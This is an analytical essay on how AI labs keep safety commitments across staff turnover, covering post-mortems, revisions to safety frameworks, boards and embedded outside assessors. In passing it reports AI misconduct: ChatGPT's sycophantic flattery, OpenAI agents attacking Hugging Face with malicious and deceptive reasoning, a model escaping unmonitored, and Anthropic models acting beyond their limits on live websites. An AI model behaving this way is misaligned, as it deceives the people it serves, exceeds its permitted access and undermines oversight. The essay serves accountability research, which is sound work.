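Google's engineers decide in advance which events require a post-mortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's guide to running reliable services, lists the usual triggers, which include any loss of data, an outage above a certain size and a problem that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in an event can also request a post-mortem. If teams decided afterwards, people embarrassed by the incident might find reasons to avoid one.

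The people involved in an incident start the post-mortem by writing a timeline. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented 66-minute outage at a service that searches Shakespeare's works. At 14:51 the news reports a newly discovered sonnet, at 14:53 traffic rises 88-fold, and at 14:54 the service begins to fail. The writers then record who noticed what and what they tried, including a whiteboard calculation that was wrong by a factor of ten.

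Next they look for causes. The surge in traffic triggered the outage, but the underlying cause was an old bug. Whenever someone searched for a word that appeared nowhere in Shakespeare, the software tied up a little of the computer's capacity and never released it. The new sonnet contained such a word, and many people were searching for it.

The writers then list actions, nine in this case, each with a named owner. Some actions would prevent a repeat of the failure, and others would limit the damage from a similar one. Senior engineers check the draft, the team shares the final version widely, and someone tracks the actions until the owners finish them.

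A post-mortem is *blameless* if its writers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. The writers ask why an engineer had misleading information, or why the system let her make the mistake, instead of whether she was careless. Google's reasoning is that people who expect punishment hide problems.

In *Postmortem Action Items*, Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) drew on thousands of Google's post-mortems and identified lack of follow-up as the most common shortcoming. They warn that nobody will complete an action without an owner, and advise wording each action so that anyone can tell when it is finished. For example, "add an alert whenever more than 1% of requests fail" is better than "investigate monitoring", which could go on for ever.

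Completed post-mortem actions can still help after the people who wrote them have moved on. A later Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes how faulty software erased the disks of a whole class of servers around the world. A similar incident happened three years later, but Google reports that the actions from the first post-mortem greatly reduced the damage.

Unfinished actions are more vulnerable to turnover. The nine actions in the Shakespeare example have five owners. If people left at the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI, there would be a 39% chance that at least one owner would leave within six months. Someone therefore has to track the actions and reassign those of anyone who leaves.

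### Do reviews improve performance?

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples of people who held debriefs, which are structured discussions of a recent event. These people outperformed comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but their figures match a change in rank rather than output. The average team or person with a debrief would do better than about 75% of those without one, or 71% if three extreme results are left out.

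This is encouraging for discussions that averaged 18 minutes. But 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations, and many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also note that earlier research had not adequately covered the delay between an event and its review, or whether temporary teams benefit as much as established ones. Their results are good evidence for prompt reviews by the people involved, but only weak evidence about what a new team would learn from reviewing a decision made four years earlier.

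Rocket launches provide evidence over longer periods. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai found that organizations that launch vehicles into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai warned that managers sometimes respond to a failure by firing people or replacing the entire workforce instead of learning from it.

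The statistical method behind such findings has a flaw, however. Suppose a rocket company never learns anything and every tenth launch fails. Within each set of ten launches, the number of past failures stays the same, and the launch that fails is the one with the most past successes before it. In a regression that includes both running totals, past successes will therefore seem to make failure more likely. Since the true failure rate is constant, past failures must then seem to make it less likely, as if the company had learned from them.

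Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this happens with random data too. They then applied a method without the flaw to more than 111,000 American liver transplants and found little sign that hospitals learned from a patient's death. If anything, the next patient at the same hospital was more likely to die within a day. They list Madsen and Desai's work among studies that used similar methods, but do not claim to refute it, because the extra variables in those studies may reduce the problem. I trust the general advice to study failures more than any estimate of how much organizations learn from them.

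### From Challenger to Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on flights before the Columbia accident. Each safe return made the known fault look more acceptable, and both times managers discounted engineers' concerns shortly before the shuttle was lost.

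The Columbia accident board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. The Challenger commission had recommended a safety office with authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but the board found that safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Someone tracking the 1986 recommendations could have marked this one as done. Lunney and colleagues would have wanted a clearer end point, such as "the safety office has its own budget and can stop a launch".

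NASA missed a warning a few months before Columbia's last flight, when foam damaged one of Atlantis's booster rockets. According to the University of Colorado Denver, NASA did little to follow up because it regarded that flight as a success. A major review came only after foam destroyed Columbia, when investigators recommended 29 changes.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers how organizations can learn from rare events. They can study a single event in more detail and from more points of view, and they can treat near misses and imagined events as a kind of experience. But near misses are ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, one person may conclude that the system is dangerous and another that its safeguards work.

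They also distinguish reliable learning, in which members come to share a stable account of what happened, from valid learning, in which the account helps them predict and control events. An organization can have the first without the second, as when many NASA managers wrongly agreed that foam was a maintenance problem. A post-mortem that everyone at a lab accepts could be wrong in the same way, and after enough turnover nobody would remember the evidence against it.

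### Three reports on AI incidents

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too quick to flatter users and agree with them. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then, a week after the rollout, a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025) found the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage.

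OpenAI admitted in the longer report that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but that it released the model because users in a trial liked it. The company called this "the wrong call" and promised six changes, such as treating bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block its launch. It signed the report only as "OpenAI", named nobody responsible for any change and set no deadlines. One change was to improve its tests, which is hard to mark as finished. A promise such as "By 1 July, the head of testing will add a sycophancy test that can block a launch" would be much easier to check.

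OpenAI questioned how it approved releases, but not its strategy of releasing models to learn from their use. It wrote that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, the assumption behind that strategy. It also suspected that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy. None of the six changes settled whether it would keep training on those ratings.

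METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, led a more independent review after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026) announced the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 27 August, about six weeks after the period the review covered. He works at Redwood Research, a safety research organization, and investigated with two METR employees. None of the three took payment. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced under the same title.

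The investigators examined what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were outside their scope, so they had no list of actions to assign owners to, and they did not judge the company's wider strategy. METR had asked for something broader a few weeks earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted labs to log such incidents and find out how training and working conditions had produced the motives behind the worst ones.

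When readers discussed the report on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one objected that the investigators could answer only seven set questions about a single week. Another thought they could not be truly independent while OpenAI controlled their access. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

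The investigators also relied on OpenAI's own models to read the huge volume of records. In one case, the model's analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A lab that uses AI to search its records for the reasons behind an old bet could have the same problem.

Anthropic wrote its own report on 9 October 2026, after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. At least one case dated from July, and the affected police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Because the suspension took effect at once, it needs no owner to carry it out, but someone has to decide when to lift it. It limits what a model can do during a test, but leaves open the strategic question of whether Anthropic's training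 methods can produce models that stop when they meet a restriction.

### Bets that never cause an incident

When the new head of the invented lab's detector project replaces "at least 90 of 100" with "useful signals" in 2027, no service goes down and no data disappears, so none of Google's usual triggers for a post-mortem would apply. No system failed when sparse autoencoders disappointed Google DeepMind or when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, either.

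Even after a serious incident, reviewers examine only the methods that were in use at the time. If a model escapes from a test environment, they will examine the environment and the monitoring. They have no reason to examine a method for supervising far more capable models, because nobody is using it yet, so they would not find out if it were hopeless.

Incident reviews may take time away from long-horizon bets. Suppose a safety team of eight handles 12 incidents a year, and each incident leads to nine actions that take three working days apiece. That is 324 days, or about 18% of the team's time if each person works 220 days a year. Each action may be worthwhile on its own, but nobody will have compared the actions with the research they displaced.

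The imagined events that March, Sproull and Tamuz describe offer one remedy. In 2025, the detector's team could imagine that the project had failed by 2028 and write the post-mortem. Someone might suggest that the planted deceptions all came from short conversations, while real deception took days to develop. The team could test that explanation immediately. The exercise would not show how likely each imagined failure is, so the team would still need real results before giving up on the project.

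### A research institute gives up on its own programme

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, made a long-term safety bet by starting a research programme into how to build AI systems that people could understand and align. Although no accident had forced it to reconsider, MIRI announced in December 2020 that progress had been limited, that the programme had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches.

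Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director throughout those three years, so a leader responsible for starting the programme was still there to report on it. This counts against the idea that people always cling to their own bets.

MIRI's review was hard for outsiders to check. MIRI kept most of the research private by default, so outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong, the researchers had been unlucky, or three years had been too short. MIRI had also not published criteria for what would count as failure.

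MIRI is a research institute that sells no models, so it had no launch to protect and no customers who relied on the method, though it depended on donors who might have stopped giving. An AI lab may find it harder to admit that such a bet failed if it has cited the bet as a reason to trust its next model.

### A review written in advance

The invented lab could have written most of its strategy review in January 2024, before anyone had a result to defend.

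| Part of the review | What the lab writes in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Prediction | In January 2026, the detector will catch at least 60 of 100 new planted deceptions |
| Final test | It will catch at least 90 of 100 in January 2028 |
| Assumption | People will go on reading a sample of conversations and can cope with 10 misses in 100 |
| Stopping condition | In January 2026 it catches fewer than 40, or a simpler method does as well |
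| Reviewer | An executive who did not approve the project |
| Successor | The researcher's deputy, who also signs the proposal, and then a second named colleague |
| Reasons for an early review | The leader leaves, the team merges, or someone wants to change the goal or an assumption |

The gap between 40 and 60 allows for luck. If the lab stopped the project at any score below 60 on a test with 100 examples, it would have about a 46% chance of abandoning a detector that was exactly on track and really caught 60% of deceptions. The same detector would score below 40 less than once in 10,000 tests.

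The researcher leaves in October 2025, and her deputy takes over. In January 2026 the detector catches 45, which misses the prediction but does not meet the stopping condition. The executive has to decide whether to continue, and she has to write down why. She might give the team another year, on condition that it also tests longer conversations.

When the lab stops human review of conversations later in 2026, the assumption behind the threshold of 90 no longer holds. This prompts an early review, which should lead the lab to raise the threshold. In 2027 the head of the merged group can still propose "useful signals" as the new goal, but the executive sees it next to the old one. If the detector then catches 60 in January 2028, the board knows the original bet has failed and can ask whether the detector is worth keeping for another purpose.

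A researcher who wants to protect her project could set targets that almost any project would meet. Suppose a sound project would pass a milestone 99% of the time and a hopeless one 95% of the time. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the project is sound should be only 51% confident after a pass. If the figures were 80% and 20%, a pass would raise that confidence to 80%. The reviewer should therefore ask how often a hopeless project would pass, and reject milestones that a sound project is barely more likely to pass.

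AI also changes quickly enough that a test from 2024 may be obsolete by 2026. The team should be free to replace it, provided it runs the old test one last time alongside the new one. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the detector improved or the test got easier.

A stopping condition can end a project that was about to work, so the executive should be able to overrule it, but only with a written reason and a new date. If she overrules it three times, her successor will be able to see that from the record.

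### Whether removing blame removes accountability

Dennis Thompson objected that the 9/11 Commission left out who had done what, and the same objection could apply to blameless reviews. Managers who know that no review will ever affect them personally also have one less reason to take care.

A blameless review can still name the people involved. In the Shakespeare example, anyone can see which engineer took which step, and colleagues can ask her why. This meets Bovens's requirements that people explain their conduct and answer questions about it. Google also treats ownership as a source of accountability, so an engineer who accepts an action and then ignores it is accountable for that. The blameless format protects her only from punishment for honest mistakes.

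There is some evidence that this makes people more candid. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually answered 2–5%, but said that 70–90% were treated as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported as a result.

Fear for their careers made the Argentine loan officers more honest, but their bank punished concealment more than failure. A lab can do the same. It should penalize a manager who drops a public threshold without telling the board, but not a researcher whose prediction turns out to be wrong.

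Senior decisions also need closer questioning than operational ones. An engineer restoring a service has minutes to act on the information she has, while executives choosing a four-year strategy have months and can ask for more evidence. A reviewer should therefore check whether the executives acted sensibly on what they knew and whether they should have known more, instead of assuming that they did their best.

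Public reports can leave out names as long as the board receives a version that includes them. The public can judge OpenAI from its statement that "we" decided to launch the sycophantic model, but a board would need to know who overruled the testers' doubts and why.

Blameless reviews matter even more once people have left. The detector's designer has no duty to come back in 2028, and she probably won't if she expects the meeting to be about whose fault it was.

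## Safety frameworks, named roles and boards

The invented lab's hypothetical 2024 strategy review assigns duties to an executive and a deputy, who may both leave before 2028. Safety frameworks assign some duties to a role instead, so that a successor inherits them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy and dates the first to September 2023. Frameworks mostly govern how a lab tests and releases models, so they would not cover a research bet like the detector. But labs have publicly revised them several times, so outsiders can follow what happens to a promise over the years.

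### Which office holds each duty

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides that a risk is acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
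| How the text changes | The same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust | OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026 | The company reviews it at least once a year, and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" check the result |
| Record of changes | Nine versions, with a change log | Two versions, with reasons for the second in an announcement | Four versions, with a list of changes for the latest |

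Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most specific of the three. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions, checks that the policy has enough resources, interprets unclear passages and handles staff reports of possible breaches. Reports about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. One weakness is that the two people who have to follow the rules also propose changes to them, so the board is the main check on any attempt to relax them.

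Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities, but doesn't identify who holds them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research group GovAI, objects that readers cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Readers also can't tell who wrote the latest changes. Version 3.1 was the first to come out without an announcement. Anca Dragan and Helen King signed the announcements of the first version (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024) and the third (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), so outsiders knew whom to ask about those versions.

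A safety framework can name a role without ensuring that somebody is doing the job. Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" of Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy names no deputy and sets no deadline for filling the post. If the officer resigned the day before a risk report needed approval, staff could not tell from the policy whether the chief executive could approve it alone. Adding one sentence would fix this, for example by requiring the board to name an acting officer within a week and barring approvals until it does.

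At Google DeepMind, outsiders wouldn't know that a post was empty. At OpenAI, several teams shared the duties while Preparedness had no single head.

### One promise through nine versions

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company "committed to pause" development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

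The promise kept the same form for more than two years. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.1 (2025) repeated that the safeguards had to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold if it had implemented "the ASL-3 Required Safeguards", a stricter set of protections, and completed a further assessment.

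Meanwhile, Anthropic changed what the promise required:

- In version 2.0, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own stopped triggering stricter safeguards automatically and became a reason for more testing. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not need the stricter safeguards.
- In version 2.1, Anthropic stopped promising to define the tests for each new level of safeguards in advance. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.
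- In version 2.2, the stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk.

Someone who compared only the central sentence of each version would have missed all three changes.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise itself. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the current text, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

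Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

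The four later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic "may consider pausing" in other situations too. Version 3.2 authorized Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external review. Version 3.3 revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons and made "minor terminology changes". In July 2026, version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research, on which both remaining promises depend. Anthropic wrote that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons.

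### Was it a lesson or a dropped promise?

Anthropic openly explained its February 2026 change in the introduction to the current policy, which describes the old commitment, the new approach and the reason for the switch. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. But the change log gives this rewrite only two sentences and a link, while it explains many smaller changes at length. A reader in 2030 who relied on the log might overlook the most important revision.

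Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it expected the promise to backfire. The reason is serious, but it is a forecast. Anthropic had not tried pausing and found that it did harm, and it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old rules, crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The rewrite took effect two weeks later, when the old rules were close to requiring this extra work. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was escaping an obligation, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the threshold did not require one.

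An earlier revision looks more like a lesson from experience. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. After a year, the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the short interval made teams rush instead of improving their methods. It extended the interval to six months, or to a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms). The new rule was also easier to meet, so evidence that the tests became more thorough would support the company's explanation.

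### The case for revising, and the case against

Labs have good reasons to revise their frameworks. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative in 2026, and following an obsolete rule wastes effort. Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially". Both it and Anthropic argue that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI's current rewrite of its safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that checks every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing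 power required, and OpenAI now requires it for the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. OpenAI's willingness to accept that much extra computation suggests it has probably learned from the incident.

The case against safety frameworks is that outsiders learn little from a lab's promise until the lab has to give something up to keep it. Suppose a lab makes ten promises. Eight never affect its plans, but the other two would each delay a launch, and the lab rewrites them a month beforehand. An auditor who compares the lab's conduct with its current rules will find that it kept every promise. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures. Staff who report breaches also have to judge them against the rules in force. Neither arrangement is designed to detect that a lab has dropped a promise.

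Critics made related objections to the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in 2025. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi replied that the first version's highest level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief, and argued that a company needs to track such a danger well before it arrives.

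In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold, the first model to do so.

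The threshold influenced OpenAI, since the company paused some training and strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI started to rewrite the rule within two weeks of first needing it, so this case is not a clean test of the rule. We will know whether the new rules are stricter only when OpenAI publishes them, which it appears not to have done by early December. David Robinson, who helped draft the current version, left in October, so the company may have to explain the changes without him.

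Labs could revise their rules and still be tested against them by applying each old rule one last time before replacing it. In February, for example, Anthropic could have said whether it expected version 2.2 to require a pause in the following six months. Critics would have had less to object to if no pause was expected, and otherwise the board would have known that replacing version 2.2 meant giving up a pause.

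Anthropic already does something similar for its softer targets. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, keeps past editions available and grades itself on the results. The company can change a goal, but says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious only because it could not meet it. When it achieved the goal of launching several ambitious security research projects in April 2026, it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for those projects. A document like this would have protected the detector's threshold of 90 better than a proposal that nobody kept.

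### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A board committee can outlast several heads of safety. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and describes the committee's job as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee also has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch.

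Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When he joined in 2024, OpenAI listed Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman among the directors on the committee. Taylor now chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. Most of the senior staff on the original committee changed roles within a year, so the outside directors seem to provide more continuity.

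In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and this committee. He will also attend the company's board meetings, without a vote. Christiano has some of the independence and some of the inside knowledge that Dennis Thompson wanted in overseers. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a non-profit research group and evaluated AI models for the US government. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will not work on OpenAI matters or model evaluations. Because he left OpenAI two years before it announced Superalignment, he has no first-hand knowledge of why that team did not get its computing power.

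Christiano does not assume that the committee will succeed. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

There is little public evidence of whether the committee meets that standard. OpenAI appears never to have published a case in which the committee blocked or delayed a model, and it has not said who ordered the slowdown of August 2026. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Christiano joined. The committee may have intervened privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing its job while its questions and judgments stay secret.

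Power over releases may also come too late for some risks, because a lab can work on better algorithms for months without releasing anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in November Christiano said of labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". If the committee came to agree with him, OpenAI's response would show whether the committee's authority over "safety and security practices" extends to research inside the company.

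### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has gained powers as the company's own promises have become more flexible. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly.

The trust's most important power under the policy applies when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot then approve the risk report by themselves, and both the board and the trust have to agree. This partly makes up for the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, because the company now needs the consent of people who do not run it before it can rely on this argument. But the trust has no veto over the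 policy itself, so the board could remove this requirement after only consulting the trust.

The policy does not name the trustees, set their terms or explain who replaces them. Neither its change log nor Anthropic's page of updates records the trust demanding a review or refusing to approve a report. The trust may have had no reason to do either, since an outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information.

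Both companies could make these bodies easier to judge by publishing a short annual record of how many decisions each one reviewed, how many it changed and which members took part. They could also stagger the members' terms. If a committee had six seats with six-year terms and replaced one member a year, two of the people who approved a four-year bet would still be on the committee when its outcome was judged, provided nobody resigned early.

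## Outside assessors, law and former staff

Trustees and directors can question a lab's leaders, but the public rarely hears what they asked. Outside assessors, courts and former employees can speak more freely, and they can hold a lab to a promise after the people who made it have left.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with access to a lab similar to that of its employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that led the August investigation of OpenAI's agents, had begun work as embedded assessors. The six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні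 співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI followed a month later, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR again, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Between them they will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two of the four have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

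| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and cheating |
| Who controls access | Anthropic, which promises "employee-like" access | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, which decides on each further request |
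| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research may also explain the limits on its work. These rights let readers tell whether an assessor found no problems or had no chance to look for them.

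The public loses more from the restriction on internal-only models than from the redactions. A lab's unreleased models usually resemble its future systems most closely, so tests on them provide the most useful early evidence about a long-horizon bet. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings in full, so the evidence will at least reach people who can question management.

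Critics think OpenAI has given outside assessors less access than it promised. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Turnover cannot explain the gap, because Altman was in charge both when he made the pledge and when OpenAI announced the programme. OpenAI may still close the gap, since Transluce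 expects a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

### Whether assessors look at strategy

Most of this work concerns models that already exist. Apollo Research will ask whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers might show that a current training method is failing, but they would not settle whether OpenAI's board should spend another two years on a method meant for much more capable systems.

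METR's role at Anthropic comes closer. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its commitments, which would seem to include a commitment to detect most model problems by 2027. He also wanted them to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research in its February risk report, then published its original review, an updated one and an appendix on the differences between them. A similar appendix could have helped the invented lab's board when the detector's goal changed.

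But neither company has announced that an assessor will review its long-term research bets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the risks from AI agents inside those companies during a single month. Repeating the exercise would show how those risks change, but a bet on a future method could fail without affecting the results.

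Adding strategy to an assessor's work would not take much time. The lab would provide a list of its announced bets, with the test, date and person responsible for each, and the assessor would check once a year whether anything had changed. An assessor that had recorded the detector's threshold of 90 in January 2024 could have asked the new head in 2027 why he dropped it. The assessor would need permission to keep the list after its contract ends, and would need a copy that isn't on a company laptop, since the laptop has to be returned.

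### Assessors change jobs too

If the members of a six-person team left independently of one another at the rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI, there would be a 97% chance that at least one remained after four years, but less than a 1% chance that all six did. A six-week assignment is a bigger obstacle to continuity than turnover, because it ends long before the results of a four-year bet are known.

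People often move between assessors and labs. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, then at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led work on a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had hired and dismissed both. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a project inside the non-profit set up by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI committee that hears assessors' complaints.

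Assessors who have worked at a lab know where to look, but moves between labs and assessors also give an assessor a reason to go easy on a possible future employer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", and Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. A lab's competitor can also own part of its assessor. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, was among the investors in the 2025 funding round of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

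Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR.

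The last objection, that the company can end the arrangement, is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR's only sanction is publicity. Publicity counts as a consequence under Bovens's broad definition, and expelling METR would itself make news, but this might not be enough if the company had a strong commercial reason to end the arrangement.

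In the United States, a bank's senior examiner generally has to wait a year before working for that bank, and the lead partner auditing a listed company has to hand over after five years. A five-year limit would suit safety bets well because one assessor could follow a four-year project from proposal to verdict, and someone new would still have to review the file.

### What the law makes labs write down

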